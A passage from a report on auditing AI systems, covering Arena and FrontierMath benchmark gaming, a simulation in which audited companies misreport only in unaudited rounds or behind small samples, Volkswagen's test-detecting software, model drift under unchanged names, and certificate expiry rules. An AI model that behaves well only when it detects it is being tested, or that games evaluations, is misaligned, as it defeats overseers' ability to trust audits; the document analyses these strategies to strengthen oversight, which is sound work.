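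Meta replied that it experimented with many versions and had optimised this one for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled its entry "experimental". But Yann LeCun later told the Financial Times, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". The team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

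This case comes closest to proven gaming among the AI cases. The tested model differed from the released one, and a senior insider said the purpose was to improve the numbers. A commitment to the entered model, with proof that this model produced the answers, would have exposed the switch.

Arena has since tightened its rules. The April 2026 version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires a provider that wants a public listing shortly before a model's general release to confirm in writing that the pre-release and released versions are identical. Arena still relies mainly on the provider's word, but if it finds that the versions differ, it removes the model until it can test the released one.

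### Publishing the best of many attempts

A provider can also benefit from testing many versions and publishing the result of only one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined data on 2 million Arena votes and 243 models. It found that between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 unreleased versions in the main Arena, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies on the leaderboard.

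The same problem arises when an auditor secretly makes five draws and shows the regulator only the best one. Each score is based on a limited number of votes, so it contains some chance error. If N versions are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the highest score exceeds the true one on average by about 1.5σ for 10 versions, 2.0σ for 27 and 2.2σ for 50.

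To see the size of this error in practice, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The 95% margins were about ±21 points, which implies a σ of about 11. At that precision, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097.

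Arena objected that the error margins of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a provider that publishes only the higher score still benefits from the noise. Arena's argument about the size of the effect was stronger. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from ten versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena pointed out that the result depends on how much the versions are assumed to differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own estimate, assuming no real difference in quality, was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. An 11-point lead corresponds to winning about 51.6% of the votes.

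Arena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any provider could use it, and that it published a score only for the model the provider released. Willison replied that this left out the main problem, that a company could test dozens of models, publish the best score and withhold the rest.

Under the 2026 rules, a model that its provider tested anonymously before release keeps a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on it after release. The new votes deal with luck as a fresh test set does, but a version that wins because Arena's visitors happen to like its style will keep its advantage however many new votes are cast. Arena considers it good that testing helps providers find their best models. A certificate stating only that Arena visitors prefer the model would be accurate, but it would take other evidence to show that the model is better for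 processing insurance claims.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of versions a provider may test at once, for example to three. The current rules still allow several private versions, whose results go only to the provider, so leaderboard readers can't tell how many attempts a score took.

### Privileged access without proof of misuse

Companies whose models take part in the Arena can also collect the prompts that visitors send them. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. To test the effect of training on Arena data, they varied its share in a training set of constant size. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed test of 500 prompts that resemble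 Arena's. Arena objected that an AI judge scores that test, so the result may not carry over to human voters. The experiment shows that companies with access to the data have an opportunity to train on it for higher scores, but nobody has shown that Google or OpenAI did so.

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set. Epoch AI admitted that it had not communicated this clearly enough. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, someone replying on Epoch AI's behalf added that Epoch AI's contract had limited what it could disclose, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. OpenAI denied using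 the problems to guide development of its o1 and o3 models.

There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders had no way to check. A promise not to train on the problems also does not rule out using them to choose between versions of a model. The holdout set was meant to be the safeguard, but bruce pointed out in *bruce's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, that it did not yet exist when the dispute began.

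A small holdout can reveal only a large advantage. Suppose a model solves about a quarter of the problems, and an auditor compares its results on 250 problems the provider has seen with those on 50 it has not. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about 13 percentage points, so a gap between 35% on the familiar problems and 25% on the new ones could be due to chance.

Whoever writes a test can also distort it by choosing questions after seeing the answers. Wohnig and colleagues criticise Humanity's Last Exam for this, because the benchmark's organisers kept only questions that five specific models had failed. Those five then score worse than other models of the same ability. In the extreme case, two models could each solve half of all possible questions, yet score 100% and 0% on a test made up only of questions that the first solved and the second failed. Wohnig and colleagues note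 that the bias may be unintentional. An auditor can avoid it by committing to the questions before any of the audited models has answered them.

### Misreporting between audits and behind small samples

A provider can benefit from knowing when the auditor will check, even if it knows none of the questions. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a figure about itself twelve times over six years, while an auditor checks only some of the reports.

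Suppose the insurer has to report the share of customers' appeals that it settles within a month. The true share starts at 50% and moves up or down at random, typically by about two points per round. The insurer reports a share r and the number n of appeals behind it, which is either 1,000 or 100. In an audited round, the auditor learns the true share m and objects if

|r − m| > 1.96 · √(r(1 − r)/n)

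The right-hand side allows for chance. It is 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 appeals and 9.8 points for 100 when r is 50%.

The auditor chooses its policy first, and the insurer then chooses one of five reporting strategies:

- Drift adds five points to the true share in every round.
- Cherry-pick calculates the share in five different ways and reports the highest result.
- Delay reports the share from two rounds earlier.
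- Attrition applies when the true share is below 40%. The insurer then reports on only 100 appeals and adds five points.
- OffAuditDrift reports honestly in audited rounds and adds five points in all the others.

Three of the auditor's policies differ only in when it checks. It checks the sixth report, every third report, or four reports drawn at random and announced in advance. Under the "sample floor" policy, it checks every third report and also objects to any based on fewer than 500 cases. Under "escalation", it checks the fifth and ninth reports, but if it finds a gap of more than four points, it checks every report after that.

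The table gives the average number of rounds before the auditor objected, over 30 runs. Runs in which it never objected count as 12 rounds.

| Strategy | One audit | Every third round | Announced random dates | Sample floor | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Cherry-pick | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Delay | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Attrition | never | never | never | 2.0 | never |
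| OffAuditDrift | never | never | never | never | never |

The attrition runs start from a true share of 30%, because the strategy is rarely active at 50%.

OffAuditDrift escapes detection because the auditor checks only honest reports. With audits every third round, eight of the twelve reports go unchecked. Each covers 1,000 appeals and overstates the share settled on time by five percentage points, so the insurer falsely reports 400 appeals as on time. Under escalation, that number rises to 500. The auditor starts with only two audits, finds no gap in either, and so never adds more.

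Attrition goes undetected even if the auditor checks every round. The insurer overstates the share by the same five points, but with only 100 appeals, the auditor's allowance for chance is more than five points. Under escalation, the auditor responds to the gap by checking eight reports instead of two, but still never objects because each report covers equally few appeals. The sample floor catches the strategy at the first audit, but it would also catch an honest company that had only 100 appeals to report, so the auditor needs a way to tell the two apart.

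This failure depends on who bears the burden of proof. The simulated auditor objects only when a gap is too large to be chance, so weak evidence helps the company. An auditor who calculates a confidence bound, as in the certification rules based on Clopper–Pearson, makes the uncertainty count against the company. If the insurer reports a share of 35%, the 95% lower bound is about 27% with 100 appeals and over 32% with 1,000, so a small sample makes it harder to qualify. The auditor would still have to draw the 100 appeals itself, because the insurer could otherwise pick the ones it had settled quickly.

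Checking many reports also produces false alarms. Burnat and Davidson simulated an honest company whose reports contained ordinary sampling error. With four audits, the auditor wrongly objected at least once in 16.5% to 19.5% of runs, depending on the policy. A stricter threshold reduced this to between 4% and 6.5%, but it delayed the detection of cherry-picking from 2.7 rounds to 4.2 when audits took place every third round.

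Burnat and Davidson did not fit any of these parameters to real companies. They chose a five-point misstatement and a tenfold difference in sample size so that both failures would appear. The model includes no profits or penalties, so it can't predict which strategy a company would prefer. Detection also doesn't lead to any correction in the model. The results show how particular audit rules fail against particular strategies, but not how often companies use those strategies.

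### Keeping the audit dates secret

Announcing random dates gave no protection against OffAuditDrift, because a company that knows the dates can plan around them however they were chosen. Burnat and Davidson therefore repeated this part of the simulation with the four dates kept secret. They tested two simple strategies for a company that doesn't know the dates. When the company added five points in every round, the auditor caught it in all 30 runs, after 1.3 rounds on average. When it guessed four dates and reported honestly only on those, the auditor again caught it every time, after 2.1 rounds on average.

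The second result follows from the 495 ways to choose four rounds out of twelve. The company misreports in the eight rounds it did not pick, so it escapes detection only if it guessed all four dates correctly, a 1 in 495 chance.

A more cautious company would do better. If it misreports in k rounds, the probability that at least one of them is audited is

1 − C(12 − k, 4) / C(12, 4)

The chance of being caught is 33% for a company that misreports in one round, 58% for two and 86% for four. A company that misreports only once escapes two times in three, so the penalty must be at least twice the gain to deter it. Secret dates make regular misreporting risky, but a single well-timed false report may still be worthwhile.

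Fixing the number of audits also gives away information, because after the fourth audit the company knows that the remaining rounds won't be checked. With four random dates out of twelve, there are 1.6 such rounds on average. The auditor can avoid this by checking each round independently with a probability of one in three. The average number of audits is still four, but the company never knows whether it has had its last one.

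The auditor can publish a salted commitment to the dates beforehand, so that nobody can accuse it of picking rounds after reading the reports.

Air pollution data from the United States provide a field test of the same mechanism. Many official monitors measured particle pollution only once every six days, on dates the Environmental Protection Agency published in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements to compare the air near these monitors on monitored and unmonitored days. Neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so a regular difference between the two kinds of day would suggest that people were reacting to the schedule.

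Zou found that particle levels were about 1.6% lower on monitored days. The reduction was concentrated in periods of high pollution, when an area was most at risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. The average effect is small, but the measurements cover whole areas, including pollution from sources that had no reason to react. The simulated insurer had to falsify a report, whereas here the air was actually cleaner on monitored days. An insurer might similarly add human reviewers for the week of an announced audit.

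Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position and the pattern of speeds. The software switched the emission controls fully on during a test and reduced their effect on the road, so secret test dates would not have exposed the company. In September 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using this software and said that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Volkswagen admitted using the software and pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

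Volkswagen's gaming of emissions tests is beyond dispute, because engineers wrote software for that purpose. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy in the cars' emissions by driving them on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

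## How long audit results stay true, and how long current rules let them stand

An honest audit can still mislead if the system changes afterwards. The risk is greatest for a company that rents its model. Suppose the insurer builds its claims system on a language model accessed through a provider's API. The provider can update, replace or retire the model when it likes. The insurer answers to the regulator for the system's decisions, but it doesn't control the model and may not notice a change.

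### One audit, repeated over 13 months

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how well an audit result holds up in this situation. A language model read a start-up's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then said whether to invest and how many euros. In the basic version, the pitch was always for the same AI language-learning tool, and only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The 36 names signalled gender and one of six origins. The six universities were Harvard, Oxford, Tsinghua and a less prestigious one from each of their countries. Each model saw each of the 216 resulting profiles 25 times, so a run took 5,400 calls.

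The first wave, in September 2025, covered four models. The second, exactly a year later, covered six, including the successors of the first four. In the third, five weeks after that, Facchini put six different pitches to six models. The three waves took 248,400 calls in total.

By the second wave, only one of the four original models was still available in the same way. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411. Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, had withdrawn DeepSeek V3.1 from the service that Facchini had used. All three withdrawals came within nine months of the first audit. OpenAI still served GPT-4.1 under the same dated name, but its pattern of preferences was different.

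Facchini measures each preference with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average amounts divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. GPT-4.1 invested in every start-up, so its preferences appeared only in the amounts. Five of the nine effects were as follows:

| Effect on the amount | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
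|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French rather than white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese rather than US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British rather than US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

In money, the premium for an elite university fell from about €17,000 to €13,000.

The evidence of a change is good for the overall pattern but weak for any single row. If nothing had changed, a joint test of all nine effects would show a difference this large with probability 0.005. No single change is statistically significant after allowing for nine comparisons and the small number of names. There were thousands of calls but only six French names, so one or two unusual names could create an apparent effect. The October run gives a rough idea of ordinary fluctuation. The elite premium moved by 0.01 in those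 five weeks, compared with 0.10 over the previous year.

The prompts were byte-for-byte identical in both years, so the wording did not cause the change. But the 2025 run did not record which model the server named in its replies, so the saved program code is the only evidence that GPT-4.1 gave those answers.

### Version drift and product drift

Facchini distinguishes two ways a rented model can change. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model behind the name but serves it differently, for example with new safety filters, default settings or infrastructure. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name.

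In July 2026 Anthropic brought back its Fable 5 model with a new safety filter and unchanged weights, which is version drift. On 8 October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is product drift. Google announced the switch in its changelog, but the old name kept working. A redirect like this is more dangerous for a relying party than a shutdown, because a shutdown stops the insurer's system and somebody has to act, while a redirect leaves it deciding claims with a model that nobody has audited.

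Facchini cannot tell which kind of drift occurred with GPT-4.1. OpenAI may have changed how it served the model or, in principle, substituted another one. An auditor who sees only the answers cannot distinguish between the two.

When a provider retires a model, its customers usually move to the successor. Facchini therefore asked whether the old audit still described the new model:

| Original and successor | Elite premium (d) | Elite premium (euros) |
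|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 → 0.34 | 12,966 → 24,987 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.7 Flash | 0.42 → 0.41 | 32,141 → 21,051 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 and V4 Pro | 0.24 → 0.77 | 31,421 → 75,055 |
| Mistral Large 2411 and 2512 | 0.23 → 0.51 | 24,084 → 19,691 |

In all four pairs, the successor's overall pattern differed significantly from the original's. For the elite premium alone, only DeepSeek's change remained significant after the strictest correction. The OpenAI comparison is the cleanest because Facchini tested both models on the same day. In the other pairs, the two measurements were a year apart, so version drift in the original model could explain some of the difference.

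The two columns often give different results. Mistral's premium more than doubled when measured by d but fell in euros, because the new model's amounts varied much less. An auditor with a limit in euros would have recorded an improvement, while one with a limit on d would have recorded a deterioration. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave only about €9,000 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts paid to funded founders would have missed most of the new model's preference.

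The direction of the preference did persist. All 16 runs with the basic pitch, across five providers, showed a premium for elite universities. In tests of six models with six pitches each, the premium was significant in 33 of 36 combinations, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini concludes that the whole class of models has the bias, but that the evidence for it applies only to one model on one date. One proposed remedy is therefore to audit a provider's successive models as a class.

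A regulator can use such an audit to decide what to look for in the next model, but not to establish that the next model meets a numerical limit. The premium ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 in runs with the same pitch. Facchini also chose this property partly because it was large and common to all the models. He developed most of the theory after seeing the first two waves. A claims model's failure rate may not carry over to its successor in the same way.

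### A change within five weeks

One model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, changed substantially between September and October 2026. Its elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88, or from about €37,000 to €71,000, although the model's name and Facchini's settings were the same. If a certificate had required a premium below 0.80, an auditor could have issued it in September, when the 95% interval was 0.66 to 0.77. Five weeks later the interval was 0.82 to 0.93, entirely above the limit.

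It is unclear whether this was a lasting change. Facchini repeated each model only once, and conditions during the October run were uneven. The first five rounds of profiles took 48 minutes, and the other twenty took 18. GPT-5.6 Sol's results are even harder to interpret. Its premium halved over the five weeks, from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September run. An auditor who tests an unstable model in a single session may measure only how it behaved during that session, so spreading the challenges over several days is safer.

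The other three models that Facchini reran under unchanged names, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Large 2512, showed no reliable change.

Earlier research was similarly mixed. In the best-known study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks in March and June 2023 and found large changes in how each model handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. Another group later compared an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 on 18 biases in managerial decisions and found largely consistent answers. Neither the old results nor the new ones establish a standard period for which an audit stays valid, and Facchini declines to propose one.

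### What providers tell their customers

A customer could repeat the audit whenever the model changes if the provider always announced changes in time. Facchini examined this in the public documents of the five providers and Together AI:

| Company | Stated minimum notice of retirement | Notice for a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (GPT-4.1) |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months (Mistral Large 2411) |
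| Google | None for stable models | 3.5 months (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for redirects | Removal date only (DeepSeek V3.1) |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Still in service (Claude Fable 5.1) |

OpenAI and Mistral both gave half the notice stated in their own policies. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. None of the contracts Facchini read guaranteed a stable model or a fixed notice period before changes. The stated periods are in documentation that the provider can edit at any time. Large customers may negotiate better terms privately.

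These periods also apply only to retirement. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure settings a few times a year and that these changes can alter the same model's output, but it does not publish the dates. None of the documents records a change that would explain the shift in GPT-4.1 or in Claude.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) studies disclosure more broadly. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience, without public disclosure that would let outsiders track it. The change can be to the weights, the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model), a safety filter, or the rule that decides which model answers a request. The paper scores nine providers and seven hosting companies on what an outsider could verify from public documents and ordinary API access. The providers averaged 44% of the available points.

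| What an outsider can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to fix the exact version | 5 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to match the served model to its safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |

Most providers publish safety results, but nobody outside can verify that the results describe the model now in use. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives detailed scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not state which of the dated versions in the API produced them. Anthropic came closest to identifying the tested model, because it names a fixed version and states that it tested the final release. However, some of its published figures are the highest results from several internal versions. Customers also have to trust that the provider is serving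 the named version with the same filters and system prompt.

A model can change many times under one name. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over nineteen months. The same model can also differ between sellers. Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not have, so an audit of one does not automatically cover the other.

Better identification is technically possible. Replicate, one of the hosting companies, labels each deployed version with a hash and keeps old versions available, so an auditor can return to the same one. The customer must still trust Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies. If secure hardware provided a signed statement with each answer, as in the *Attestable Audits* protocol, the customer would need to trust Replicate much less.

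Outsiders who test models for changes may face legal trouble. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking in their terms of service, either explicitly or through broad bans on competing uses. They propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest. One researcher did all the scoring, and the other then checked the evidence. A low score means that a provider has disclosed little, but it does not prove that the provider has secretly changed its models.

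### The periods now in force

The main legal and industry rules let audit results stand for one to five years. The table lists each rule's maximum period and what can end it sooner.

| Rule | Longest period | What ends it early | Who must notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City bias audit | 1 year | No separate rule for a changed model | The employer, who watches the date |
| EU certificate for AI in regulated products (Annex I of the AI Act) | 5 years | A substantial modification, or a finding that the system no longer complies | The company selling the system, then the certification body |
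| EU certificate for listed high-risk uses (Annex III) | 4 years | The same | The same |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | 3 years, with yearly checks | Serious failures in the company's management of AI | The company, then the certification body |

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that substantially helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023, employers have been allowed to use such a tool only if it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. It may use records of the tool's past decisions, so some of the evidence can be older than the audit. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and the date it began using the tool. If the provider of the underlying model later redirects the model's name to a new model, that date stays the same, and the law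 does not require a new audit because of the change. In Facchini's study, three of the four models disappeared before a one-year audit would have expired.

The European periods are longer. Article 44 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 44 Certificates* reproduces, limits certificates to five years for AI in products such as medical devices and four years for the high-risk uses in Annex III. The certification body can extend either after a re-assessment. None of the four models in Facchini's first wave will have been available for two full years. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and plans to shut it down in January 2027. A system that runs on a rented model would probably have to change models at least twice during a four-year certificate.

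Under Article 43(4) of the Act, a high-risk system must undergo a new assessment after a substantial modification. The Act's 2024 text defines this as a change that the original assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that its maker specified in advance do not count as substantial modifications. The certification body can also suspend or withdraw a certificate if it finds the system no longer complies.

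The European Union's July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), rewrote Article 43(3), on AI in regulated products, but did not change the rules in Articles 43(4) and 44. It also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the amendment, the duties are delayed by 16 months for Annex III systems, to December 2027, and by 12 months for Annex I systems, to August 2028.

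Most Annex III systems will never have a certificate that can expire, because only the biometric systems listed there can require an outside certification body. The maker of a recruitment tool does its own assessment, which has no fixed end date. It must do a new assessment after a substantial modification, but it is also the first to judge whether a modification is substantial. The maker can hardly know whether a change affects compliance without testing the changed system. That testing is much of the work that the definition of a substantial modification was meant to spare makers when changes are minor.

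A maker that rents its model may not learn of the change. The amended Article 25 requires a written agreement between the maker and the model's supplier, specifying the information and technical access the maker needs to comply with the Act. A careful maker could use this agreement to demand notice of every change, but the article does not mention such notice, and Facchini reads the Act as setting no minimum notice period. The maker is still responsible for monitoring its system throughout the system's life.

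ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Certification bodies normally issue three-year certificates, carry out a smaller surveillance audit at least once a year, and repeat the full assessment before the third year ends. The company must report major changes to its management system, and the certification body can respond by carrying out an extra audit or by suspending or withdrawing the certificate. Three years is more reasonable for this certificate than for a test result, because a company's procedures usually change more slowly than its models. But because the certificate covers procedures, it gives little information about any particular model. An insurer could replace its claims model with a worse one and keep the certificate, as long as it followed its procedure for approving new models.

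### Aviation puts the burden on whoever makes the change

Under the AI Act, an assessment stands until a change proves to be substantial. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes an aviation standard with the opposite presumption. DO-330 covers software tools that engineers use to build or check aircraft software. If engineers want to reuse a tool that has already qualified, there are three cases:

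1. The tool, its requirements, its documentation and its operating environment are all the same. The old qualification stands.
2. Only the environment is different. The applicant must show that the new environment is equivalent and that the tool's requirements still apply. Otherwise the qualification lapses.
3. The tool itself has changed. It must qualify again, but an analysis of the change determines which parts of the old evidence remain valid.

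The need for a new qualification depends on whether the change affects the link between the tool's output and the safety objectives that the output supports, not on the size of the change. A one-line correction can require a new qualification, while a large change to the tool's menus may not.

Under this rule, a new safety filter would end the insurer's certificate unless somebody showed that the filter did not affect decisions on claims. An insurer that rents its model could not show this alone, because it can't see what the provider has changed. It would have to demand version records and notice of changes from the provider, or choose a provider that offers them. The rule would therefore give providers a commercial reason to disclose the information that Abraham and Bucknall found missing.

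The comparison has limits. Zietsman relies on a secondary account of DO-330 and uses it to promote his own framework for the documents that instruct and govern AI systems. He also acknowledges that aviation's methods do not transfer directly to AI models. Those methods assume that the same input always produces the same output, so engineers can trace each behaviour to a written requirement. An auditor can only show statistically that two versions of a language model behave alike, which requires a rule for how much difference to accept.

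### What reviewers and auditors propose

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) takes a similar view of the burden of proof. Among other things, it recommends that every safety case state how long it is valid and justify that period. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing its own aims. Six outside reviewers examined that safety case over three months, and the paper reports their findings.

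Their reason is specific to arguments from inability. Google DeepMind's policy was to assume that if one model stayed below a warning threshold, models developed before the next regular test would too. But the safety case depended partly on the model's weak situational awareness, meaning its understanding of its own circumstances. Developers try to improve this awareness because it makes products more useful, and doing so weakens the safety case. The reviewers therefore want each case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. A case could then end without anyone announcing a new version, or even when the company has changed nothing but discovers that the model can do more than the original tests showed.

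Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check according to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A training run, a new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Automated monitoring would continuously check the API's behaviour and configuration, and raise an alert if either moved outside what the auditor had certified.

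They combine this with live certification, in which the auditor keeps a current record of the assumptions behind each certificate, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. When an assumption fails, the certificate is no longer fully valid, and the auditor flags or downgrades it until a review is complete. This would help a regulator who looks up the insurer's certificate in March, because a document from the previous September can't show that the provider redirected the model in October.

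Most of the necessary infrastructure does not exist yet. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that audits with certificates that degrade automatically might be possible in early 2027 if investment began soon, but said even that was uncertain. At the second of their four levels of assurance, auditors take a less ambitious step and verify that the model they examined is the one in use.

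Abraham and Bucknall suggest three kinds of trigger, each with its own consequence:

- A capability trigger applies when results on a set of benchmarks shift beyond a threshold, refusals change significantly, or a dangerous ability appears. It requires a full re-evaluation.
- A drift trigger applies when answers to a large fixed set of prompts move beyond a threshold under an unchanged name. The provider must update its documentation.
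- A component trigger applies when the provider alters a part such as the system prompt, a filter or the routing. The provider must log and disclose the change within a set time.

They offer no tested thresholds. They warn that a provider could keep its model steady on the monitored prompts while it drifts on others, though doing so is harder if the prompts rotate or some stay secret.

### Fixed periods against event triggers

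A fixed period is simple to enforce because the regulator can check the expiry date without any information from the provider. But any single date will be too late for some changes and will force some companies to repeat an audit of a system that has not changed. An event trigger, which requires a new audit when a change occurs, could be faster and cheaper, provided that someone notices the change and reports it.

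Facchini's cases show why that condition matters. Google, Mistral and Together AI published the dates they removed the three original models, and Google published the date of the redirect to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A customer who followed the announcements could have ordered a new audit each time. No announcement explained the shift in GPT-4.1 or the jump in Claude's premium, so a trigger based on announcements would have missed both. Yearly audits would have detected the GPT-4.1 shift within a year. If the jump in Claude's premium lasted, a certificate issued in September could have remained wrong for almost eleven months.

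Only repeated measurement can catch an unannounced change soon after it happens. The insurer's auditor could score a small random sample of decisions every month and suspend the certificate if the results became clearly worse. A sealed audit suits this kind of monitoring, but small samples would detect only large changes, and the auditor would have to correct for the number of checks.

Triggers can also be too sensitive. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of their most basic audit of a leading developer at roughly $300,000 to $600,000. If a provider changed its infrastructure four times a year and each change required a complete audit, the annual cost would be $1.2 million to $2.4 million. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting to small changes. A provider that loses its certificate after every change might also delay useful changes, such as a better safety filter.

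Aviation's third case suggests a compromise, in which an analysis of the change determines how much of the audit to repeat. Another solution is to agree on some changes beforehand. As Zietsman explains, the US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical AI describe planned changes in advance, and the performance limits beyond which they must submit the product again. The AI Act's exception for changes specified in advance is similar. An insurer and its auditor could agree, for instance, that a new version may replace the old one after passing a smaller test on fresh claims. They would have to work out the size of that test statistically.

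A company that expects to lose money from a re-audit has a reason to call its changes minor. The safest default is therefore to suspend the certificate after any change to the model, its prompts, filters or tools, unless the change was part of the agreed plan or the company shows that it makes no material difference. Certificates still need a fixed expiry date because some changes may go unreported and undetected. For a system that uses a rented model, the evidence gives little support for a certificate lasting more than a few months. If the provider offers neither fixed versions nor a record of which version produced each response, the auditor can't identify the system well enough to certify anything beyond its behaviour on the days of the test.

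## Statistical rules for expiry, renewal and updates

An expiry rule works only if the regulator can check whether the certificate has ended. deVadoss therefore writes a certificate as a formal claim with eight parts. The insurer's might look like this:

| Part | In the insurer's certificate |
|---|---|
| Configuration | A digest of the model version, prompts, tools, memory and resource limits |
| Declared mix of uses | 95% ordinary claims, 5% complex ones |
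| Failure threshold | 5% |
| Certification level | 0.025, the accepted risk of certifying a bad system |
| Monitoring level | 0.05, the accepted risk of a false alarm later |
| Horizon | The next 20,000 claims |
| Fallback | Human adjusters decide |
| Permitted policies | The model may decide claims up to €10,000 and must pass on larger ones |

This configuration is certified to fail on less than 5% of insurance claims in the declared mix. The certificate expires when the running system's digest differs from the certified one, when a monitor raises an alarm, or when the system has decided 20,000 claims. Adjusters then take over until the system passes a new audit.

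### What ends the claim, and what the fallback costs

Any change to the model, prompts or tools changes the digest and ends the certificate, so nobody has to argue about whether the change was substantial. This is very strict for a system that looks things up in a collection of documents. If the configuration includes the insurer's policy library, and the library grows by one policy a day, the certificate ends every day. Zietsman would let the insurer declare a limit for such cases, and re-evaluate the system only when the library has changed by more than that limit.

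A digest also can't cover parts that the insurer can't see. If the insurer rents its model, the provider can add a filter without changing the model's name, and the digest stays the same. The monitor is then the only protection before the horizon, and it reliably detects only large changes. deVadoss simulated 2,000 streams of 2,000 decisions each, in which the failure rate jumped halfway through. When the rate rose from 2% to 20%, the monitor raised an alarm in every stream, after 55 decisions on average. When it rose to 8%, the monitor caught the change in only 45% of streams, after 490 decisions on average. These figures assume that somebody grades every decision correctly and immediately.

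The fallback also has costs. If the model's failure rate rises to 8% while adjusters make mistakes on 1% of claims, handing over 1,000 claims avoids 70 wrong decisions. If each wrong decision costs €1,000, this saves €70 per claim, so the switch pays only if an adjuster costs less than €70 more per claim than the model. A regulator that counts only the system's failures would favour withdrawal however much the adjusters cost. deVadoss therefore wants incident reports to include how many cases went to the fallback and what that cost.

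The insurer can cheat by understating the share of complex claims in its declared mix. Suppose its model fails on 2% of ordinary claims and 15% of complex ones, and complex claims make up 30% of the total. The true failure rate is 5.9%, and the model would pass an audit of 400 claims sampled in the true proportions less than 1% of the time. If the insurer declares only 5% complex claims, the auditor samples in that proportion, so the expected failure rate drops to 2.65% and the model passes 63% of the time.

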